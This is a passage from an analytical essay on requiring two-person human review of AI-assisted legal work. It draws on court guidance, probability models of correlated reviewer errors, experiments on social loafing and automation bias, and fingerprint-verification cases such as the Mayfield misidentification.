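The State Bar of California's practical guidance of November 2023 also puts responsibility on the individual lawyer. Lawyers must critically review, validate and correct what generative AI produces, and cannot delegate their professional judgment to it. The guidance does not call for a second lawyer.

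### Court guidance in England and Australia

In June 2025, the High Court in England ruled in *Ayinde* that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. If a solicitor researches a point with AI and a barrister relies on the result in court, both must check it. This can produce a two-person check in practice, but a solicitor working alone does not have to find a second reader. The court also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure that their lawyers comply.

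Under official guidance, judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for material produced in their name. A judge may ask a colleague or clerk to check an AI-assisted draft, but remains responsible for it.

In Australia, too, lawyers remain responsible for AI-assisted work under practice notes from the Federal Court and the Supreme Court of New South Wales, which are cited in *The Four “Rs” of Legal AI* (2026), an article by the consultancy BRG. The New South Wales note, as first issued, requires whoever writes AI-assisted submissions to verify that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant, without relying solely on another generative AI tool. The note therefore requires a human to check the citations, but it does not require a second person.

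### Whether to extend the two-person rule

The best argument for extending the EU rule is that its rationale also applies to other legal decisions. The recital justifies two reviewers by the harm a false match can do, and a wrong ruling or asylum refusal can do as much harm. It therefore seems inconsistent to let one person approve an AI-drafted judgment that sends someone to prison when two must confirm a facial recognition match.

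The best reply is that the tasks differ. Comparing two images is a limited task that two trained people can do separately. Checking whether a judgment follows from a long case file can take days, and two competent lawyers may reasonably disagree. A rule that works for face matches might cause long delays in court without producing a clear answer. This reply is weaker for the parts of a judgment that a reviewer can check against a source, such as its citations, quotations and statements about the evidence.

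A second argument for extending the two-person rule is that professional duties often take effect too late, when a lawyer faces sanctions for an error that has reached a court. According to BRG, Australia's chief justice, Stephen Gageler, said in November 2025 that judges were acting as "human filters" for arguments made with AI. If judges are finding errors that lawyers should have caught, a two-person rule could move some of that work back to law firms.

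The National Law Review article argues for one approval instead. In its proposed workflow, AI drafts, a lawyer approves, and software records who approved and when. The article treats accountability as what legal AI lacks. Two approvers could make it unclear who is accountable if each blamed the other. But a firm can add a second reviewer and still hold one signer accountable, so this is a better argument against shared responsibility than against a second check. The article also gives no evidence that recorded approvals reduce errors.

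BRG recommends matching oversight to legal risk, with limited review for low-risk administrative tasks and more for client advice and regulatory matters. That approach would allow a two-person check for the most serious work, but it counts against requiring one for all work. A universal rule would be especially hard on lawyers who practise alone, because they would have to find an outside reviewer and protect their clients' confidential information. It would be almost unworkable for people who represent themselves.

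A 2025 article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog challenges the assumption that adding people makes technology safe, and asks under what conditions it does. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reviewers need enough information to understand the system and enough power to change the result, and automation bias may still interfere. A second reviewer with ten minutes and no access to the case file would formally satisfy a two-person rule but catch very little.

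The case for extending the rule is stronger for rulings and asylum decisions than for lawyers' filings. An opposing lawyer has a reason to look for false citations in a brief before the judge relies on it. Someone who receives a faulty ruling often has to appeal, and an asylum seeker may have no lawyer to notice the mistake. If lawmakers extend the rule to such decisions, they should state that each reviewer must check the evidence and legal sources, because "separately" makes it too easy for the second reviewer to sign without checking.

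## What probability says about adding a second checker

A second reviewer may catch most of the errors the first missed if they check carefully, but will catch none if they sign without checking. We can use probability to work out how large the gain is between those extremes and what reduces it. The error rates in the worked examples below are invented.

### If the reviewers miss errors independently

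Let m be the probability that a reviewer approves a wrong recommendation. Suppose m is 20% for each reviewer, and an AI tool has produced 100 wrong citations. The first reviewer approves 20 of them. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, she is no more likely to miss those 20 than any others, so she approves four of them. The probability that both miss an error is m², which here is 4%.

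Engineers use the same calculation for backup parts. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey explain in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that if one part fails one time in ten, two independent parts both fail one time in 100, and three all fail one time in 1,000. They add that social loafing can stop people from behaving like independent parts.

A second checker can also raise the chance that a whole document is free of errors. If a brief contains three wrong citations and a reviewer's chance of missing each one doesn't depend on the others, one reviewer lets at least one through about 49% of the time. Two reviewers whose misses are independent of each other do so about 12% of the time.

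### If they tend to miss the same errors

Give each wrong citation a score of 1 if a reviewer misses it and 0 if they catch it. The correlation between the two reviewers' scores, r, is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. If both have the same miss rate, the probability that both miss an error is:

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the probability that two independent reviewers both miss an error, and the second is the amount correlation adds. The second term follows from the definition of r, which is (P(both miss) − m²) / (m(1 − m)). If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, m(1 − m) is 16%, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 8 percentage points to the 4% that independent reviewers would both miss. The pair then misses 12% of errors, three times as many.

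| Correlation r | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Share of all errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 16% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

Nuclear safety analysts have used an equivalent formula for over four decades. Their method, THERP, sets r at 5% for "low" dependence between two human errors, 14.3% for "moderate" and 50% for "high". Yang and Park (2026) say in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that those values never had a documented basis. They estimated r from student operators on a reactor simulator and got values from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rested on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so the results are weak evidence about two separate people.

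Their way of estimating r from counts would still be useful to a law firm. Suppose a firm plants 200 wrong citations in practice briefs, and two reviewers each miss 40, including 24 that both miss. If the misses were independent, the second reviewer would miss 20% of the 40 that the first missed, or eight. The actual overlap is 16 more than that, and the most it could be is 32 more, so r is 16/32, or 0.5.

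The reviewers' rate of agreement is a poor substitute for the correlation between them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) explains that two checkers that catch 80% and 91% of errors will agree on about 75% of them by chance alone. The paper compared AI systems looking for planted errors in astrophysics papers and found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 for six of the systems.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), a study closer to law, tested how well people and four AI models could distinguish real evidence photographs from AI-generated ones. The correlation was 0.66–0.84 between any two models and 0.26–0.34 between people and a model. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fake images, compared with the 9.9% expected if their misses had been independent. The participants were lay people judging photographs, and the study reports no correlation between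 two people, so r for two lawyers remains unknown.

### Why two lawyers may miss the same errors

In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (2011), a manual for US nuclear risk analysts, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues attribute linked errors to a shared mindset, which misleading information, heavy workload and time pressure can reinforce. If a checker knows and trusts the person whose work she is checking, and doesn't have to fill in a form, their errors are likely to be linked. Analysts using the manual should assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker looking over someone's shoulder, unless they have a compelling reason to assume less.

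Two lawyers at one firm may have had the same training, which taught them to confirm that a case exists but not to check whether it was later reversed. They also read the same persuasive AI text. A gap in their shared database misleads them both. Both may also skim the last few citations as the same deadline approaches.

Training can lower each reviewer's miss rate and still increase the correlation between their misses. In *Tool and Trainer? (2025)*, a cancer-diagnosis experiment, one group that had AI help was individually more accurate than the group without AI, but lost slightly more of its collective accuracy to shared errors. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.25 between their misses. Then 8% of errors get past both. If identical training cuts their miss rates to 15% but raises the correlation to 0.6, about 10% get past both.

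A blind check stops the first reviewer from influencing the second, but their misses will still be correlated because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose that of 100 wrong citations, 80 are to invented cases and 20 are to real cases that don't support the point. Each reviewer misses 5% of the first kind and 80% of the second, or 20% overall. Even if the reviewers never communicate, about 13 of the 100 errors will get past both of them, and nearly all of those will be citations to real cases. To catch more of these, the second reviewer needs a different method or more time with the opinions.

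### If sharing the task reduces effort

Social loafing raises m, each reviewer's miss rate. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 20% of errors, but each member of a pair misses 35% because they rely on each other. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 35% of 35%, or about 12%, which is still better than one reviewer working alone. The pair loses this advantage only when each member's miss rate reaches about 45%, the square root of 20%.

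When the two reviewers' misses are correlated, a much smaller rise in each person's miss rate cancels the benefit of the second check. At r = 0.5, the benefit disappears when each person misses about 31% of errors. At 35%, the pair misses about 24% of errors, so the firm would be safer with one reviewer who knows that nobody else will check.

Adding a second reviewer who only removes errors can make the result worse only if the first reviewer becomes less careful. If he still misses 20% of errors, the two together will miss no more than 20%, even if she is careless. A firm should therefore help the first reviewer stay careful, for example by telling him which errors he missed and she caught.

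In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) models each checker as weighing the effort of checking against a penalty that everyone suffers if an error gets through. Adding a colleague makes one person's miss less likely to matter, so each person checks less. The team improves only if a 1% rise in a person's miss rate reduces the marginal effort of being more careful by more than 1%. If the two percentages are equal, a pair misses as many errors as one person working alone, which is the 45% break-even point in the example. The model assumes a shared penalty, so a firm can weaken the effect by holding each reviewer responsible for their own misses.

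### Sagan's argument that more people can mean less safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known case against simply adding people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He was writing about calls for more guards at US nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks, and he described three ways the extra guards could backfire. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists them as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats every safeguard at once, such as a gap in the database both reviewers use. Social shirking is the loafing described above. Overcompensation means taking more risk because the system seems safer. For example, a partner might accept a tighter deadline because two people will check the brief. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of the three, including common-mode error.

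Sagan illustrated shirking by assuming that each added person lowers individual reliability by 15%. As Cymek and colleagues describe it, a crew of two or three does better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, gives the starting effectiveness as 75% for one guard, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60% effective each and 84% effective together. Five are only 56% effective together, and six are 0% effective.

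Bunn objected that the collapse depends on subtracting a fixed number of points for each new guard. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness to 85% of its previous level, the group's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. He added that no public data showed which curve was right, and suggested using security exercises to find out.

The dispute matters little for a two-person check, because a second guard raises effectiveness from 75% to 84% in Sagan's version and to 87% in Bunn's. Sagan's example is therefore a better argument against a fourth or fifth reviewer than against a second. But both calculations assume that the guards' failures are otherwise independent. With a correlation of 0.5, Sagan's two guards would be 72% effective together, slightly worse than one alone.

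### When fewer misses justify more false alarms

If either reviewer can block a citation, the pair rejects more wrong citations than a single reviewer would, but also more correct ones. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct citations. If these errors are independent, both reviewers approve a correct citation 90.25% of the time (95% × 95%), so the pair wrongly rejects 9.75%, almost double the rate for one reviewer. In a motion with 30 correct citations, the pair would reject about three on average, compared with one or two for a single reviewer.

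In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways for organisations to approve projects. In a "hierarchy", both reviewers must approve, so a project with probability p of passing one review passes both with probability p². In a "polyarchy", either reviewer's approval is enough, and the probability of acceptance rises to p(2 − p). Requiring both approvals therefore lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

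Sah and Stiglitz choose between requiring one approval and requiring two by asking what the organisation should do when two reviewers disagree. If it would do better on average by rejecting disputed items, it should require both approvals. If it would do better by accepting them, one approval is enough, and a second review of an approved item is pointless.

If 50 of 1,000 citations are wrong, and two independent reviewers each miss 20% of the wrong ones and reject 5% of the correct ones, they will disagree on about 90 correct citations and 16 wrong ones. Rejecting every disputed citation is worthwhile only if a wrong citation does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If a better AI tool makes only ten errors in 1,000, this threshold rises to about 29 times. Requiring two approvals therefore becomes harder to justify as AI improves, unless the errors that remain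 are especially harmful.

For most citations in a court filing, the trade is probably still worth it. A false authority can bring sanctions and damage the rest of the argument, while removing one of several supporting cases does little harm. But if the disputed case is the only authority for halting a deportation, dropping it without another look could lose the motion. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) found the conditions that favour the looser rule more plausible for economic projects, where rejecting a good idea has a real cost.

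A third reviewer who settles disagreements offers a middle course. The table assumes that all reviewers have the same error rates and err independently:

| Rule for accepting a citation | Wrong citations accepted | Correct citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer approves | 20% | 5% |
| Both reviewers approve | 4% | 9.75% |
| Either reviewer approves | 36% | 0.25% |
| A third reviewer decides if the two disagree | 10.4% | 0.7% |

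The third reviewer approves most of the correct citations that a strict rule would have blocked, but also some of the wrong ones. In practice the third reviewer would probably miss fewer than 20%, because they would know which citation was disputed and why.

The order of work matters too. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) point out in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that the higher reviewer in a hierarchy sees only what the lower one has approved. This saves work if the first reviewer rejects a lot. With the 1,000 citations above, it would spare the second reviewer only about 9% of the checking, and she could not approve a correct citation that the first reviewer had rejected.

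### What the model leaves out

Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers tell each other only whether they approve. Lawyers can also explain their reasons, which may settle a dispute correctly without a vote. But discussion can do harm if it starts too early. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that social influence can make people's errors more correlated, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that an AI system many people consult privately is a new source of such influence. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before they talk, and should not both ask the same AI tool to explain a difficult opinion.

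The examples also assume that both reviewers have the same skills. If their strengths differ, the pair can miss fewer errors than independence predicts. Suppose half the errors are false quotations and half are bad legal judgments. One reviewer misses 5% of the false quotations and 35% of the bad judgments, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 20% of all errors, but both miss the same error less than 2% of the time. If both were strong on quotations and weak on judgments, they would both miss about 6%. This is another reason to pair an insider with an outsider, as in the deportation example, as long as each checks everything.

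Reviewers cannot detect some errors from the sources they have. For example, they cannot use a database to tell that a client's account is false, or to find a decision that the database does not contain. If 5% of errors are of this kind and an independent pair misses 4% of the rest, the pair misses 8.8% overall. Adding more reviewers cannot bring that figure below 5% if they all use the same sources. Sagan made a similar point about safety systems in a passage quoted by Farnam Street, a website about decision-making: "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". For errors that the shared sources cannot reveal, a second database or a call to the client is more useful than another reader.

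## Experiments on pairs who check automated systems

Probability calculations can show how much social loafing a two-person check can withstand, but only experiments can measure how much people loaf. Much of the research comes from psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin, who had participants, many of them students, check automated systems or search for errors, alone or with a partner. No known experiment has tested pairs of lawyers checking AI output. The closest legal evidence comes from law students and judges who reviewed AI advice while working alone.

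### Partners who check at the same time

In 2016, Cymek and colleagues put 36 people, 35 of them students, in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. An automated system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber, for example "temperature high", and announced its response. Participants had to click on two readings to verify a diagnosis fully, and they had five seconds to start. They were also doing mental arithmetic and refilling a cooling system. Clicking on a reading is similar to opening a cited case because it takes a little time and skipping it usually has no visible consequence.

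Some participants worked alone. The others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses, and that the researchers would evaluate only the team's result. The workstations were not linked, and the researchers combined the partners' records afterwards, counting a diagnosis as checked if either person had checked it.

The session had 144 trials over 48 minutes, and the automation never made a mistake. People working alone fully checked about 112 diagnoses on average, while people who thought they had a partner checked about 85. Together, two partners covered 125. That is more than 112, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The pairs' lead came mostly in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked more as they gained practice, while people with partners checked slightly less.

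Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, but their data are also consistent with a partial benefit. The pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked, 40% fewer than the roughly 32 left by the solo participants, and a study of this size can't reliably tell such an improvement from chance. Loafing still reduced the number of diagnoses the pairs checked. Two people who each checked as often as the solo participants, and chose their checks independently, would have covered about 137. Because the automation never failed, the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many errors they missed.

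*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), a follow-up by Cymek, included automation failures and tested whether expecting individual feedback would help. Participants who had a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. Participants who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures. Their combined results were better than one person's.

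The feedback was due only after the experiment, so participants could not have learned from it during the task. Expecting it was enough to change their behaviour. A law firm could easily do the same by telling both reviewers in advance that each will see a list of the errors they missed. Recording only the pair's joint approval is closer to the condition in which people put in less effort.

### Blind and primed second checkers

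Two lawyers usually check a document one after the other, so the second may know what the first found. Cymek and Dietrich Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022, again with a chemical plant and competing tasks. Cymek (2024) summarises the results in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Neither person reduced their effort when the second could not see the first's ratings. When the second person saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner, they did much less checking and did not put the saved effort into their other work. Pairs still found more defects than people working alone in both experiments.

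For the 2024 study, Cymek removed the competing tasks and made the errors harder to see. Participants searched 320 grainy images, modelled on breast X-rays, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only 32 images contained an E. Each image was blurred until the participant moved a sharpening tool over it, so Cymek could record how much of it they had inspected. A coloured frame warned participants if they were taking too long.

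Sixty people took part in the blind experiment and 57 in the primed one. In the primed experiment, second checkers saw scripted marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks identified every target in the first three-quarters of the images and none of the nine targets in the last quarter. The scripted partner was like a careful first reviewer who tires late in the day and starts approving false citations.

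| | Blind experiment | Primed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found by one person alone, out of 9 | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| Targets found by the first checker | 4.47 | 4.00 |
| Targets found by the second checker | 4.10 | 3.05 |
| Targets found by the pair | 6.38 | 6.06 |
| False alarms by one person alone, in 320 images | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| False alarms by the pair, in 320 images | 3.00 | 4.28 |

The target figures in the blind column are averages over all four quarters of the session, while those in the primed column come from the last quarter. In both experiments, pairs found far more targets than one person but also raised more false alarms. The blind pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with the roughly 64% that two solo participants would together have found if their misses were independent.

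The blind results also suggest that the partners' misses were close to independent. The first checkers missed about 50% of the targets and the second checkers about 54%, so independent partners would both have missed 27%. In fact, both missed 29%, which gives a correlation of roughly 0.07. However, two lawyers have more reason to miss the same errors than strangers looking for letters in random noise.

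Priming changed how people worked. Second checkers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first checkers, and raised an average of 0.42 false alarms, compared with 3.84. Yet they found nearly as many of the unmarked targets as people working alone, and the difference was not significant. First checkers in the primed experiment seemed to try slightly harder than solo participants, perhaps because they knew someone would see their marks.

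Cymek found that neither blind nor primed pairs clearly performed better. The comparison is imperfect because she calculated the primed pairs' scores by combining the results of second checkers with those of real first checkers whose marks they had never seen. In a real primed check, the second person might relax after seeing several errors marked, or try harder after noticing that the first had missed some.

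The case for hiding the first checker's verdict from the second is therefore stronger when the second checker is busy with other work, as most lawyers are. A partner who reviews a brief between client calls is more like the participants in the 2022 study, whose effort dropped sharply when they saw a reliable colleague's verdicts, than like someone who has only one task for an hour.

The first person's reliability can also affect how carefully the second person checks. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997) is closer to legal work because participants checked a document for errors. According to Cymek's summary, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. In another experiment Cymek describes, second inspectors of copper parts who learned that their partner was very experienced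 did no worse than the others, apparently because they could see that the partner had found only 66% of the flaws. A second reviewer may stay more alert if the firm occasionally points out errors that her trusted colleague missed.

*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether partners should check separately or together. Its 198 participants worked in pairs for 32 minutes to spot trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who collaborated. Participants also did better when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse and combine it. In legal work, checking a quotation is a matching task, while judging whether a case supports an argument requires analysis. Because everyone worked in pairs, the experiment does not show how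 much better a pair is than one person.

### Pairs who follow the same automated advice

In the best-known negative result, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that two-person crews made automation errors as often as people working alone. Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. The 144 participants were students who used a simplified flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. A computer aid told them when to respond to a gauge or a point on the map. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

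The aid did not announce six events that needed a response, and it gave six false instructions. On average, participants failed to respond to 1.85 of those events and followed 3.25 of the false instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

The check was not independent, though, because both partners watched the same display, only the "pilot" could press the buttons, and the "co-pilot" had 75 multiplication problems to do at the same time. The experiment is therefore better evidence about two lawyers who go through an AI draft together than about two who check it separately. In a parallel NASA study of professional pilots, automation bias persisted in two-person crews, but no pilots worked alone, so the study could not show whether the second pilot helped.

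Skitka also tested some simpler remedies. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, which had no effect. Similar reminders failed in the Pinsent Masons case. Telling participants during training that they must verify every instruction did not help significantly either. But participants who learned how automation bias works, and which two errors it causes, followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They missed just as many unannounced events. Such training may therefore help reviewers to reject a false citation but not to notice a missing case.

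Even a lone lawyer who checks AI output is in some ways a second checker, because the machine has worked on the text first. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) tested how this affects attention by having 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects. Half of the design resembled Cymek's primed check, except that the supposed partner was a robot arm. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the images and missed five in the last quarter. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five, missing 34%, while students working alone found 4.23, missing 15%.

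Both groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area of each image. The people paired with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without registering them. This is a problem for review logs, which can show whether a lawyer opened a case but not whether she read it attentively. Asking reviewers to write down each supporting sentence is a better test of attention.

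McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. They reported that none showed two people detecting errors better than one. In experiments that came after the review, Cymek (2024) found large gains.

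The difficulty of the task may explain much of the disagreement. In the chemical plant, anyone who clicked on the two readings could tell whether the diagnosis was right, so performance depended mostly on whether people bothered to click. One diligent person could do nearly all the checking, and loafing easily cancelled the benefit of adding a second. In the letter search, people who inspected almost 90% of each image still missed most of the targets, so a second look found many more. Cymek likewise concludes that a second person is most useful when individuals perform far below the desired level, misses are much worse than false alarms, and nobody has competing work.

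In legal work, one accountable person or a database tool may confirm that a case exists nearly as well as two people could. A second reader is more likely to be worth the time for judging whether the case supports the argument.

### Law students and judges who reviewed AI advice alone

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial with 66 law students. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 real debt cases from Los Angeles and decided whether each met seven legal requirements, such as proof of who owned the debt. Half of the reviews used an AI assistant that recommended an answer and quoted the documents it relied on. Students had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's own attorneys spend roughly four.

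The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. It also helped students catch serious problems, though there were few of them. Students rejected the case in eight of the 11 reviews without AI where a defect should have blocked the judgment, and in nine of 11 with AI. When the creditor asked for more money than the original complaint allowed, students noticed in 11 of 18 reviews without AI and 17 of 18 with it.

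Students sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. The quoted sources probably helped, since students could check each recommendation against the exact words in the file. Yet students with the AI were only slightly more accurate overall than the AI alone. On whether the creditor had sued in time, for example, students working alone were right 78% of the time, the AI 87% and students with the AI 88%. Students with the AI beat the AI alone by one to three percentage points on six of the seven requirements and did two points worse on the seventh. If they corrected most of its mistakes but gained so little overall, they must also have overturned some correct recommendations. A second reviewer could do the same, so a firm should record the correct recommendations that reviewers reject as well as the errors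 they catch.

The trial's preparation shows why a second legal reader can help, although the trial itself did not test pairs. To establish the right answers, Worledge and colleagues asked trained law students to review each case independently. Any two of them agreed on 88–97% of decisions for the five requirements that some cases failed. Because most cases met the requirements, the students would often have agreed by chance. Allowing for this, their agreement was moderate to substantial. The researchers therefore added a third reader and used the majority answer.

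The same data could provide a first estimate of how often two legal reviewers miss the same AI error. The researchers had more than one participant independently review some of the cases, so they could match those reviews and count how often both people accepted the same wrong recommendation. The estimate would be rough because there were so few defective cases, but unlike the Berlin figures, it would come from legal work.

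Studies of judges have found less deference to machines. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive algorithmic risk scores, which estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found no significant effect on its outcomes, and the studies as a whole do not suggest that judges rely too much on the scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

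These findings are compatible. A judge who has handled hundreds of bail hearings already has a view about the defendant and can set a score aside, whereas a lawyer reading an AI-drafted brief may have no view about a case she has never heard of. The research on judges is therefore reassuring about advice on familiar decisions but provides little evidence about false citations.

Experience of AI errors may make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had encountered fabricated citations said they verified AI output more often. These are self-reports, and careful students may be more likely to discover a fabrication in the first place. The paper calls for similar research on practising advocates and judges to find out whether professional experience reduces automation bias.

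### Whether professional liability prevents loafing

The Berlin results may not apply to law, most obviously because the participants had almost nothing to lose. In the 2016 study, they received €15 or course credit however carefully they checked. A lawyer who signs a false brief can be sanctioned personally. Liability might therefore restore the benefit of a second person, as individual feedback did in the 2018 study. *Redundant systems influences on performance* supports this view, since accountability made people check more accurately and spend longer on the task.

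Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues argue in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains* that outside the laboratory, people often work harder in groups than alone. They attribute psychology's pessimism about groups partly to its reliance on laboratory experiments. Cymek, by contrast, suspects that people doing double checks loaf more at work than in studies, because they may feel less observed. Both effects are plausible in law firms, where a reviewer may work harder to impress a colleague, or do less when facing a deadline with nobody watching.

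But liability differs from the feedback in the experiment, where every participant in the feedback group expected to receive their own results soon afterwards. A lawyer faces sanctions only if an error reaches the court and someone notices it, which may take months or never happen. The penalty may also fall mainly on the person who signed, leaving the other reviewer with little to fear. The lawyers whom courts have sanctioned over AI errors were already liable at the time, so liability does not prevent every miss, though it may prevent some.

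Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave wrong directions. Making some pilots formally accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. If lawyers respond the same way, a rule that makes both reviewers liable will do little unless each also feels responsible for the check.

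A law firm could test whether liability works like feedback by adding known errors to AI-drafted briefs and randomly assigning each brief to a lawyer working alone, an ordinary pair, or a pair who know that each of them will receive their own results. If it does, both kinds of pair should miss about the same share of errors, and a smaller share than the lone lawyers. If pairs promised individual results miss fewer errors than ordinary pairs, liability alone is not enough. The firm could also show the first reviewer's verdict to the second reviewer in only half the pairs, to test whether hiding it matters when both people are liable.

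The trial would be hard to run well. Nobody is liable for an error in a practice brief, so the planted errors would have to go into real drafts, and the firm would need a reliable way to remove them before filing. Airports do something similar by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Lawyers who knew about the planted errors might also check more carefully than usual, which would hide the loafing the firm wanted to measure. The trial would also need to be large. If one lawyer misses 20% of errors and a pair misses 12%, each group would need about 325 planted errors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if some lawyers or briefs are much worse than others. Several firms would probably have to pool their results.

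## Fingerprint and face matches checked by a second examiner

Fingerprint examiners have already taken tests on this scale, using prints whose source the researchers knew. Their everyday work also resembles a two-person check of AI output. Software suggests whose finger left a print, an examiner compares the two prints, and a second examiner must confirm a match before the laboratory reports it.

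### How a laboratory confirms a match

The first examiner starts with a latent print, a mark that someone left by accident on an object such as a window or a bag. He notes its features, mainly the places where a ridge ends or splits in two, and enters them into a database search. The software returns a list of candidates, the prints on file that most resemble the latent. He compares the latent with each candidate and concludes that the same finger made both, that different fingers did, or that he cannot tell.

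*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery et al., 2011) explains that professional guidelines required a second examiner to verify every match but made this optional for other decisions. An examiner who confirms the wrong candidate makes a false match, the equivalent of a miss, while one who rejects the right candidate makes a wrong exclusion, the equivalent of a false alarm. Concentrating the second check on matches makes sense because a false match can put an innocent person in prison and exclusions are so numerous.

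The software ranks candidates by resemblance. If the person who left the print is not on file, every candidate is wrong, but the top-ranked one may still look like a match. AI models failed in a similar way in Demir's experiment, where they often chose the closest holding when the correct one was missing.

### The Brandon Mayfield error

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help through Interpol. According to the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, an FBI search for one of the prints returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner decided the print was Mayfield's, a second examiner verified the match, and their unit chief reviewed it and agreed.

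On April 13, the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. Two days later, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident", without having found out why the Spanish police disagreed. Agents arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19, an expert appointed by the court also attributed the print to Mayfield, and on the same day the Spanish police identified it as belonging to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI later apologised to him and his family, as the DOJ Office of the Inspector General recorded in a follow-up.

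Four experienced examiners had made the same mistake. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* attributes it partly to bad luck, because ten features of the latent print fitted both men's fingers unusually well. But the FBI's examiners also relied on five features that Daoud's finger did not have. They had apparently seen these features in Mayfield's clear print and then read them into blurred parts of the latent print. None of the five was among the seven features the first examiner had marked before the search.

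A lawyer can make the same mistake with an ambiguous opinion. If she already knows how the brief describes page 105, she may read that meaning into a paragraph that does not quite support it. The Inspector General recommended that examiners document the features of a latent print before comparing it with anyone's prints. A second reviewer could likewise read the cited page and write down what the court decided there before reading the sentence that relies on it.

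Investigators disagreed about whether knowing the first examiner's conclusion had misled the others. Several members of an international panel of fingerprint experts thought it had "tainted" the later examinations. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence that it had. The verifier, John Massey, declined to be interviewed and left no notes, but he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and he did not depend on the first examiner for work or promotion. The court's expert, Kenneth Moses, was under no pressure from FBI colleagues and still reached the same conclusion.

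Moses's error is weaker evidence than it looks, because he also knew the earlier conclusion when he did his check. The court had asked him to review the FBI's identification, and he later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His mistake suggests that the error did not require pressure from colleagues, but it cannot show what an examiner who did not know the FBI's answer would have decided. The unit chief admitted that his respect for the first two examiners had biased his review, but he was not acting as a formal verifier and did not carry out a full examination.

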